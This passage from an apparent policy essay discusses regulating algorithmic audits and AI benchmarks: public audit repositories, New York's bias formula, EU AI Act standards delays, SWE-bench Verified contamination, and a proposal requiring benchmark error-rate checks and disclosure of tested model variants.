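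Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit in a standard format to a public repository and keep old audits available. They had spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and some employers had replaced one year's report with the next at the same web address. A repository would have prevented most of these problems at little cost.

But there are good reasons to leave some choices open. New York's formula is easy to calculate, but it leaves out age and disability, and a minimum of 0.8 would encourage employers to choose data that put them just above it. A fixed formula doesn't prevent this kind of selection. Cen and Alur observe that the city's rules let auditors exclude certain historical data, such as particular periods, as long as they disclose the choice.

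Detailed standards also take a long time to write. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay to the high-risk duties gives Europe's standards committee time to finish. For stand-alone systems the delay is 16 months, during which nobody has to meet Article 10. Standards can also go out of date quickly. A late-2024 law requiring developers to report scores on SWE-bench Verified would still have applied in 2026, after OpenAI had found the benchmark contaminated and stopped using it.

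There is a stronger case for laws that specify how benchmarks are checked than for laws that specify which benchmarks developers use. A law could require any developer that relies on a benchmark score to have a random sample of the benchmark's items reviewed, including items that nobody has flagged, and to report the benchmark's estimated error rate with the score. It could also require the developer to disclose how many model variants it tested and give the auditor the failed responses. Developers could then adopt better benchmarks as they appeared, but they couldn't use an unchecked one as evidence of safety.

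Such a rule would have costs, so the sample size should depend on the possible harm. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as an error, and the different findings on BIRD and SWE-Bench Pro suggest experts would often disagree.
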